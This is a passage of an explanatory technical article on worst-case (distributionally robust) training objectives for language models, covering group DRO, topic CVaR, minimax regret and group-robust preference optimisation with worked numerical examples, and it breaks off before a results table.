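# Worst-case objectives in language model training: data mixtures and preference alignment

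## Average and worst-case training: the basic ideas

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of writing well on average. Most then train it further on people's comparisons of its answers, again averaging over everyone who gave a judgement. Averages can hide failures, because a model can predict web pages well and court rulings badly, or suit most of its raters and irritate a minority, without the average changing much.

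A worst-case objective replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever kind of text, task or group of people the model currently serves worst. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a branch of mathematics that predates modern language models. Since 2019 researchers have applied it to language models, mainly to choose the mixture of training text and to learn from the preferences of people who disagree.

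### Loss, perplexity and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over a text of $N$ tokens the mean loss is

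$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $\exp(L)$, and lower is better.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy case in the chapter *N-gram Language Models*. A language has three words, red, green and blue, and the test text is four reds and a blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words every time. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. (Such comparisons only work between models with identical vocabularies.)

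Now suppose the source of the text really does produce red 80% of the time and the other colours 10% each. Then the second model is perfect, and its perplexity still isn't 1, because the source is random. The loss that remains, here 0.639 nats, is the entropy of the source, $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$. The model with equal probabilities has a loss of 1.099 nats. The extra 0.460 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In general,

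$$\text{expected loss} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

Training can shrink only the KL term. The entropy is the irreducible loss, and the sum of the two is the raw loss. This matters a good deal for worst-case training, because a high raw loss may mean that the model has learned a kind of text badly, or just that the text is hard to predict. (Some later methods subtract the loss of a reference model, which gives the excess loss.)

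### Domains and the average objective

A pretraining corpus comes in named parts, or domains. The Pile, a public dataset of 800 GB, has 22 of them. By default about 24% of it is web text, 9% Wikipedia, 4% code from GitHub and 0.3% emails from the bankrupt company Enron. These shares are the domain weights. In the notation of Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, a method for choosing such weights, there are $k$ domains with example sets $D_1,\dots,D_k$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and the training distribution is

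$$P_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \cdot \mathrm{unif}(D_i).$$

To draw an example, we pick domain $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, then pick an example from it uniformly. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the mean loss on domain $i$, the average objective is to minimise $\sum_i \alpha_i L_i(\theta)$. A rise of one nat in the loss on the Enron emails then adds 0.003 to the sum, while the same rise on PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers with a weight of 10.7%, adds 0.107.

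This is fine if the model is later used on text with the same mixture. But The Pile set its weights by rules of thumb, and there is little reason to think future use will match them.

### The worst case and the simplex

Worst-case training starts from a set of distributions that the model might have to face. This is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, and the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell_\theta(x)],$$

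where $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. Much depends on what goes into $\mathcal{Q}$. A common choice is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within some fixed distance of the training data. That covers many possible futures, silly ones included, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a wide ball can produce an overly pessimistic model. They instead name $m$ groups in advance and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain only mixtures of those groups. This is group DRO. Others had proposed it before them, and they worked out what it takes to make it succeed in large neural networks.

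A mixture is a list of weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$, none negative, that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the simplex $\Delta_m$. For two groups it is a line segment and for three a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a single group. The worst mixture always sits at a corner:

$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

The left side is at most the right side because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. Putting all the weight on the worst group reaches that bound, so the two sides are equal.

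A plain maximum over $m$ numbers is awkward to train on because the worst group can change from one step to the next, causing abrupt shifts in training. Maximizing over a continuum of weights instead lets the weights change gradually. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked out the groups with the worst average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

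### The group DRO loop

Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, had already rewritten the maximum of $m$ functions as a maximum over the simplex and given a method for solving it. The version for neural networks repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current loss $L_g$ of each group on a small batch of data.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
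3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

In Sagawa and colleagues' basic version, each round draws one group at random, raises only that group's weight, and then renormalises the weights. The extra steps added less than 5% to the running time.

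Here is one update with two groups, equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.5$:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| exp(0.5 × loss) | 2.718 | 4.482 |
| Weight × exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.359 | 2.241 |
| Weight after dividing by the sum, 3.600 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

The model is then updated with a gradient step that gives group B's loss a weight of 0.62 and group A's a weight of 0.38. Suppose this brings A's loss to 2.1 and B's to 2.4. B's weight rises again, to 0.66, because its loss is still higher, even though the gap has shrunk. If the groups start with equal weights, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of all its losses so far. B's weight starts to fall only once its loss drops below A's.

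If B is so unpredictable that its loss stays above A's regardless of training, B's weight climbs towards one. At a constant gap of 1.0, it passes 0.99 after ten rounds. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) reports this collapse with four codebooks as the groups, each a different way of turning audio into training targets. The plain objective put all the weight on the hardest codebook, which amounts to training on that codebook alone. A KL penalty on the group weights kept all four in use. *STaR-DRO* (2026), on fine-tuning models for structured output, describes a different problem, in which noisy losses from small batches enter the exponent directly and make the weights swing erratically enough to destabilise training.

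### Why average, and what the guarantee leaves out

The theoretical guarantee for the loop applies to the average of all the parameter settings along the way, $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta_t$, rather than to the last one. Nemirovski and colleagues explain why in terms of step sizes. Small, shrinking steps can be extremely slow. In their example, minimising $x^2/10$ from $x=1$ with steps of size $1/j$, $x$ is still more than 0.01 from the minimum after a billion iterations. Longer steps approach the solution quickly but make the path noisy, and averaging the points on the path removes much of that noise. Averaging also helps in a min-max problem because the parameters are updated to lower the loss while the weights are updated to raise it. The pair can therefore circle the solution without settling on it, and the average lies closer to the solution.

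For the averaged parameters, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the best possible worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. In the analysis by Nemirovski and colleagues, who compute all $m$ group losses at every step, the error of the multiplicative update grows only as $\sqrt{\ln m}$, which is about 1.8 for 22 domains. Ordinary additive steps on the weights would give $\sqrt{m}$, about 4.7. The bound of Sagawa and colleagues has an additional factor of $m$ because their method uses only one group per step.

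All this requires the objective to be concave in $q$ and convex in $\theta$. It is concave in $q$ because the weighted loss is linear in $q$. Convexity in $\theta$ means that the loss at any point between two parameter settings never exceeds the straight line between their losses. Neural network losses are far from convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The averaging argument also fails, because it uses convexity to bound the loss of the average by the average of the losses, and the average of many good networks can be a bad network. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. DoReMi averages the domain weights and discards the robust model. The averaged weights still form a valid mixture, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is a good one.

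Non-convexity causes another problem that directly affects data mixtures. In the convex case, some fixed weighting always makes the robust model an optimal solution of ordinary weighted training. Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex counterexample with two data points and one parameter, where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. So a new network trained with the group weights from a group DRO run may not be robust.

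Theoretical progress on the non-convex case has been slow. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) still calls it a critical gap in understanding, and its own results are for a single neuron. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) treats networks whose min-max problem has a "hidden" convex–concave structure. Some DRO problems have this structure when suitably regularised.

Even a perfect optimiser would only guarantee good losses on the training data. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this with image classifiers and with BERT, an early language model. Large networks fitted every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero and there was no worst group left to favour. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with group DRO and 41.1% without. Strong regularisation or early stopping, which keep a network from fitting its training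 data perfectly, changed the picture. With each method tuned separately, worst-group test accuracies (in per cent) were:

| Dataset | Average objective | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (whether sentences agree) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Drawing equally from every group, also called stratified sampling (middle column), involves no min-max problem, yet it produced most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the language task, it did slightly worse than training without any adjustment.

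The zero-loss problem affects pretraining less, because text has entropy and a model can't reduce its loss on a large corpus to zero. Fine-tuning on a small set of human judgements may well be closer to the image case.

### Learning from preferences

After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into something that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF drew most of the attention after ChatGPT came out. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on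 problems with checkable answers.

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first depends only on the difference:

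$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward that is higher by 1 gives 73%. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network, usually a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

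Predicted preferences depend only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish that one group of people receives less reward than another. Ranking groups by reward requires an added convention for putting their rewards on a common scale.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for a policy $\pi$, the language model considered as a producer of answers, that maximises

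$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The KL term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the new model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best policy for the objective above has a closed form, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and far too expensive to compute. But write $\rho(x,y)$ for the log-probability that the policy gives an answer minus the log-probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it. Solving for the reward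 then yields $\beta\,[\rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)]$, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward-model loss, with $\rho_\theta$ for the model in training, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Before training, $\rho_\theta$ is 0 for every answer and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowering that of the other answer by 1 reduces the loss on that pair to 0.554. The gradient is largest on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

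### One formula, different aims

If $L_g$ is the next-token loss on domain $g$, then $\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ is a robust pretraining objective. If $L_g$ is instead the DPO loss on comparisons from one group of people, this is the objective that Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* to fit a model to several groups at once. The caveat about convexity also applies. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues prove that the min-max problem has an equilibrium for log-linear policies, which corresponds to training only the last layer of the network.

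People use the worst-case formula for different reasons. In pretraining, developers use it to guard against poor results on text or tasks they can't foresee. Xie and colleagues, for example, want good performance on all domains without tuning to a list of later tasks. Nobody is wronged if a model predicts old Enron emails badly, and a robust mixture would be a failure if it made the model worse at most of what people later used it for.

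When the groups are people, the worst-off group matters in its own right. Ramesh and colleagues object that average training favours the majority's preferences at the expense of minorities, and correcting that may justify some loss in average performance. They also concede that the max-min objective might be overly conservative. How much average performance to give up is partly a moral question, which it hardly is when the groups are types of text such as emails. Worst-case training on preference data can also guard against differences between the training feedback and later feedback, since the raters may differ from the eventual users or preferences may change. In that case, the uncertainty set describes feedback that might arrive later.

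In both settings, a group's raw loss includes entropy that no model can remove. If the members of a group split 60 to 40 over a pair of answers, the lowest possible mean loss on that pair is 0.673 nats. For a 90 to 10 split, the minimum is 0.325. Group DRO on the raw loss would therefore treat the more divided group as the worst served and give more weight to it, even if the model matched both groups' preferences perfectly.

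## The first worst-case language model, 2019

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, were the first to train a language model on a worst-case objective. They started from the odd result that adding newswire to the training data made a model worse at predicting reviews. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. The perplexity rose to 43 when they added 4.5 million sentences of newswire to the same reviews, which then made up only 10% of the training sentences.

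The rise amounts to about 0.30 nats per token of next-token loss. Some of it is unavoidable for a model that learns the mixture. Each sentence is presented separately and without a source label, so nothing before the first word indicates whether a review or a news story follows. A perfect model of the mixture would give each review sentence at least a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of reviews would give it. This raises the loss by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, per sentence, which is 0.29 nats per token for a sentence of eight tokens but only 0.12 for one of twenty. So for sentences of ordinary length, the missing label probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The model's limited capacity may also contribute, and so may the training schedule. If every run used the same 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, as the paper's setup suggests, the model trained on the mixture processed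 only a tenth as many review sentences as the model trained on reviews alone.

The usual remedy is to fine-tune on reviews, but this requires knowing the target in advance and training a separate model for each target. Oren and colleagues wanted a single model for many unknown uses. They assumed only that the text the model would later be used on would be a subpopulation of the training text, such as the reviews in a mixture of reviews and news.

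### CVaR over sentences

Their starting point was conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level $\alpha$ it is the mean of the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses. With ten equally common sentences and $\alpha = 0.2$, it is the mean of the two highest losses, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average. As a worst-case objective, CVaR has the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_{x} = \{\, p : \alpha\, p(x) \le p^{\text{train}}(x) \ \text{for every sentence } x \,\}.$$

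In other words, no sentence can become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in training. If reviews are 10% of the corpus, text consisting only of reviews is in the set for $\alpha = 0.1$.

CVaR is attractive because it doesn't require specifying the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on classifiers, notes that CVaR gives an upper bound on the worst-group loss when $\alpha$ is close to the size of the smallest group, even if the groups are unknown.

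But the set also contains distributions made up entirely of disfluent sentences. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language of six sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and very rare. With a small enough $\alpha$, sentence CVaR pushes all six, including the ungrammatical one, towards equal probability. The same problem occurred on real text: with $\alpha = 0.2$, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture they tried, because the hardest fifth of the sentences could consist of disfluent ones that resemble no real test text.

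Later work also points to outliers. On a dataset of online comments, *DORO* (2021) raised the worst-case accuracy of a CVaR classifier from 63.9% to 68.0% by discarding the examples with the highest loss. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) had some success with CVaR over single tokens, but with a much milder setting. At each step of pretraining GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, it dropped the easiest 5 to 20% of the sequences and then the easiest 5 to 20% of the remaining tokens, whereas the sentence CVaR of 2019 had concentrated on the hardest 20%. The 124-million-parameter model averaged 39.4% on nine benchmarks, against 38.5% for ordinary training with the same compute.

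### CVaR over topics

Oren and colleagues' fix was to let the worst case change the proportions of topics while leaving the sentences within each topic as they are. If each sentence belongs to a topic $z$, the new uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_{z} = \{\, p : \alpha\, p(z) \le p^{\text{train}}(z) \ \text{for every topic } z \,\}.$$

This set is the simplex of topic mixtures with a cap on each topic's share. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest topic's share, the caps have no effect and the worst case is the worst topic, as in group DRO. A garbled sentence can now gain weight only if the rest of its topic does too.

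To find the topics they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for sets of words that tend to occur together. It gives each word in a sentence a probability of belonging to each topic, and the sentence goes to the topic with the highest total. They settled on ten topics because this gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings. The method never looks at whether a sentence came from Yelp or from the news. (Weighting by topic has since returned in *ToReMi* (2025), which adjusts the weights of pretraining samples by topic label and training loss.)

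### A bigram baseline

Topics alone weren't enough, since some topics are harder to predict than others. Oren and colleagues therefore measured the model against the best possible model of each topic, with the loss

$$\ell(x,z;\theta) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

This is an early form of excess loss. Its average over a topic is the KL divergence from the topic's true distribution to the model.

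If reviews and news share no sentences, and a model is perfect except in how it divides its probability between them, its baselined loss on a topic with total probability $w$ is $\ln(1/w)$ per sentence. Average training on the 10–90 mixture gives such a model a loss of 2.30 nats on reviews and 0.11 on news. The worst-case solution splits the probability equally, for a loss of 0.69 on each. With the raw loss, if a news sentence has 5 nats more entropy than a review, the model must give news 148 times as much probability as reviews to equalise the losses. Reviews then get under 1% of the probability, compared with 10% under average training.

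Nobody knows the true entropy of a topic, so the researchers estimated it by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, to each topic. Bigram models are crude predictors, but they were fast enough for large corpora. If they overestimate every topic's entropy by the same amount, the ranking of the topics doesn't change, but uneven errors can change it. For example, if news has more long-range structure than reviews, a bigram model will overestimate the entropy of news by more, and the training will give news too little weight.

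### The algorithm

At each round the algorithm keeps a running estimate of every topic's share of the data and of its average baselined loss so far. It sorts the topics by loss, starting with the highest, and gives each one the largest share the cap allows until the shares add up to one. The model then takes a gradient step in which each sentence has a weight of $p(z)/p^{\text{train}}(z)$. Here is one assignment with three topics and $\alpha = 0.2$:

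| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average loss so far | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Largest share allowed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case share | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight on each sentence | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

Topic 3 has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum share of $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. Topic 1 has the next highest loss and gets the remaining 0.5, although its limit would allow a share of 1. Topic 2 gets nothing, even though it makes up most of the data. The mean loss is 35 with the training shares and 50 with the worst-case shares.

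The rule can change a topic's share abruptly. If topic 2's average loss rose gradually from 30 to just above 40, its share would jump from 0 to 0.5 and topic 1's would drop to 0. Sagawa and colleagues pointed out soon afterwards that the algorithm also had no convergence guarantee.

Oren and colleagues had already found training unstable at small values of $\alpha$, and they made three repairs. They never set $\alpha$ below 0.2, they gave every sentence a weight of at least 0.1, and they averaged past losses so that recent ones counted for more. The first repair affects their main result. With reviews at 10% of the data and $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst case can raise the share of reviews only to about a half. Text made up entirely of reviews then lies outside the uncertainty set, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the test they ran. (A half is also what the two-topic calculation above recommends,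 so this may not have cost them much.)

### What the experiments found

The researchers used the same 500,000 review sentences in every training set and varied the amount of news, so that reviews made up from 100% down to 10% of the data. They trained Transformers with the same architecture and settings for both objectives. They replaced names of people and places with tags and used one vocabulary throughout to make the perplexities comparable.

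With no news in the corpus, the two objectives did equally well. At 70% reviews, the added news helped slightly. Once reviews fell below 40%, the average-trained model's perplexity climbed steeply. With 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, undoing about half of the rise from 32 to 43 under average training. Stopping average training early, when it did best on held-out reviews, gave little improvement. Topic CVaR also came close to an oracle version that used the true corpus labels instead of topics, so relying on clustered topics seems to have done little harm.

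They then tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data. Hotel and restaurant reviewers both write about service, but hotel reviewers write about rooms and locations rather than food. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on the hotel reviews by 4 points. This result is arguably more interesting because the objective has no guarantee for text from outside the training distribution.

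Removing the baseline hurt the model less than removing the topics, but without the baseline the model became less robust as the share of reviews fell. News has higher entropy than reviews, so training on the raw loss focused almost entirely on news. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) likewise found that multilingual models trained with DRO on the raw loss performed poorly compared with single-language models.

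In most of these runs, the researchers set $\alpha$ to the true share of reviews, which a developer wouldn't know. A wrong value raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on the mixture. The cautious choice of 0.2 raised it by about 2 points when the corpus was all reviews and there was no mismatch to guard against. On the 10% mixture, every value they tried beat average training. This looks like a reasonable trade-off, at least if a large mismatch is a real possibility.

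On the 10% mixture, topic CVaR did better than average training on stereotypical reviews about large portions and friendly staff. It did worse on common news sentences and on the few reviews that read like news, such as one about an accident and an ambulance ride.

### What remained unproved

The researchers knew in advance what kind of text they would test on. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training on Yelp, mostly measured success there too, and built the training mixtures so that the test domain was scarce. With several possible targets, some common in the training data and some rare, they would have to weigh gains on the rare ones against losses on the rest.

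"Distributionally Robust Language Modeling" also doesn't compare topic CVaR with stratified sampling of the topics, the simpler method that produced most of the gain in the image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The 5.5-point improvement shows that giving more weight to scarce topics helps, but not that the weights have to come from a min-max problem.

Topic CVaR may not help when the groups a model does badly on don't correspond to topics. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested it on text classifiers, using the newer group DRO update. In one test they put the word "so" in front of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones, so that a classifier could learn to rely on that word. Accuracy on the worst combination of sentiment and "so" was 2.2% with average training, 5.2% with ten topics as the groups,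 and 67.7% with the combinations themselves as the groups. On two sets of tweets labelled for abuse, with groups defined by dialect and label, topic CVaR did no better than average training. Worst-group accuracy was 45.3% with topic CVaR and 53.2% with average training on the first set, and 16.5% and 19.6% on the second. People who use different dialects tweet about the same subjects, so giving a topic more weight doesn't necessarily help the speakers of a particular dialect.

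The largest uncertainty is scale. The paper gives no parameter count, but 30,000 batches of 500 sentences come to 15 million sentences, which is very little text by today's standards. A larger model has more capacity to learn both news and reviews, and a longer context should also help. Having to infer that a document is a review adds at most 2.3 nats to its total loss, whatever its length, which over 1,000 tokens is at most about 0.002 nats per token.

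However, *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) found that models specialised in law, medicine or accounting predicted text in their own field better than general models did. The gap showed no clear trend with model size in law and seemed to widen in the other two fields, though the data for those were limited. Larger models may therefore still benefit from a better mixture, but a gain of 5.5 points on isolated sentences is weak evidence of how much.

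## What the worst case should be measured against, 2021 to 2026

In 2019, Oren and colleagues subtracted the loss of a bigram model to keep training from concentrating on news. Between 2021 and 2026, other researchers worked out more carefully when a worst-case objective should subtract a baseline and what that baseline should be.

### The part of the loss that training can remove

For a single group $g$, the split of the expected loss into entropy and a KL term becomes

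$$L_g(\theta) = H_g + G_g(\theta).$$

Here $H_g$ is the entropy and $G_g$, the KL term, is the reducible gap. Group DRO on the raw loss ranks groups by $H_g + G_g$. If the entropies differ more than the gaps do, the ranking mostly reflects which text is inherently hardest to predict.

Take two domains with equal starting weights and a step size of 1:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 3.0 | 4.1 |
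| Entropy | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reducible gap | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weight after one update on the raw loss | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weight after one update on the gap | 0.71 | 0.29 |

With raw loss as the objective, three quarters of the weight goes to domain B, where the model is already almost perfect and more training doesn't help. Even if both domains reached their entropies, B's loss would be 2.0 nats higher than A's, so B's weight would keep climbing towards one. The worst raw loss can't fall below 4.0, so A's loss could rise from 3.0 to 4.0 without worsening the best achievable value of the objective.

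Subtracting a constant from a domain's loss doesn't change its gradient, so for any given set of domain weights, the model takes the same step either way. But the subtraction does change the domain weights, which makes the choice of constant especially important for methods such as DoReMi that keep the weights and discard the model.

In practice nobody knows the entropy of real text, which also depends on what information the model receives. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a simple proof of this dependence for groups with different recorded tests. If two groups come from the same population but one has extra test results, the best attainable loss in that group is at least as low as in the other, and usually lower, even though neither group is inherently noisier.

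### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replaced the unknown entropy with the loss of the best model in the class under consideration. The difference is the regret, and their objective minimises the largest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big[ L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \Big].$$

The subtracted term includes the entropy and whatever the architecture can't learn about that group even when trained for it alone. A regret of zero therefore means no model with this architecture could do better on the group.

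Their proof that the raw worst case can choose badly needs only two data sources and two candidate models. The first source always produces 0.1. The second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5. Each model is a single guess at the mean, with squared error as the loss:

| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the constant source | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the coin | 0.29 | 0.26 |
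| Worst loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the maximum regret gives a prediction of 0.3, halfway between the two true means. Minimizing the raw worst-case loss gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21. The coin's variance, 0.25, makes up most of the loss on the coin.

Regret is also easier to estimate from limited data, because two models scored on the same examples share much of the noise, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error from having only $n$ training examples shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for minimax regret. They also construct a case where the error for the worst raw loss shrinks only at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In that case, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about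 10 instead of 100.

Their algorithm is close to the group DRO loop, but it uses regret instead of raw loss and fully refits the model in each round. It also needs the best attainable loss for every group beforehand, which means training a separate model for each one. This takes little compute for linear regression but a lot for a language model with 22 domains.

How badly the raw worst-case objective performs depends on the problem. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies least-squares regression when the future data may differ from the training data by a bounded amount. Ordinary DRO achieves the best possible rate of regret for very small shifts, and for larger ones under a condition on the spread of the residual variation. In some other cases it falls short by a factor that grows with the dimension, and minimizing the worst-case regret instead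 avoids that gap.

Minimax regret can also give awkward results, as an example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Suppose one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, a second has 0.51 and 0.40, and a third has 0 and 1.0. Most people would choose the second over the first. The third model has the lowest loss on the first group, so the first two models have regrets of 0.50 and 0.51 there. On the second group, where the second model is best, their regrets are 0.50 and 0. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower than the second model's on one group and 0.50 higher on the other. Minimizing the worst-case loss would select the second model. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best model for a group is the result of overfitting.

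### What the constants mean

A year earlier, Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, had put both objectives into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[ L_g(\theta) - r_g \big].$$

The $r_g$ are called calibration constants. Equal constants give the raw worst case. Setting each $r_g$ to the lowest loss the model can reach on group $g$ in isolation gives minimax regret, which produces a single model that does almost as well on each group as a specialised one would.

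Other constants are possible, and one of their theorems suggests that the choice matters. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the average loss on any mixture of the groups, and let each constant be the model's loss on that group, $r_g = L_g(\theta^*)$. The worst-case objective is then zero at $\theta^*$. To get below zero, a nearby model would have to improve on every group, which would also lower the average, and a local minimum rules that out. So $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the worst-case problem too. For example, a model trained on The Pile's default weights until it reached a local minimum would be locally optimal in the worst case, for some set of constants. We therefore need to know which constants a worst-case objective subtracts before we can say much about the resulting model.

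Słowik and Bottou interpret the constants as describing which results we are prepared to accept. They imagine a group whose images came from bad cameras. Its loss will stay high whatever the model does, so with equal constants the training optimises for that group alone. Performance on the other groups may then fall until it is about as poor, in return for small gains on the bad images. A higher constant for the bad-camera group prevents this, though they add that the ideal solution is to fix the data collection.

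The same concern comes up in statistics. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) is about estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. It notes that the raw worst case contains an extra term for the noise at each site, so a few noisy sites can determine the whole estimate. Minimax regret removes this term.

### Evidence from selecting single examples

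The clearest early evidence that subtracting a reference loss matters came from image classification. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tried to speed up training by skipping unhelpful examples. At each step, their method takes a large batch and trains on the tenth of it with the highest excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus that of a small reference model trained on a separate holdout set.

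They derived the rule by asking a different question, namely which example would most reduce the loss on the holdout set if the model trained on it. By Bayes' rule, the answer is the example whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under a model that has also learned from the holdout set. Updating that second model throughout training would take too much compute, so they trained it once, on the holdout set alone, and kept it fixed.

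They compared this with random selection and with selecting the examples of highest raw loss. In some runs they gave 10% of the training images random labels. Final test accuracies (in per cent) were:

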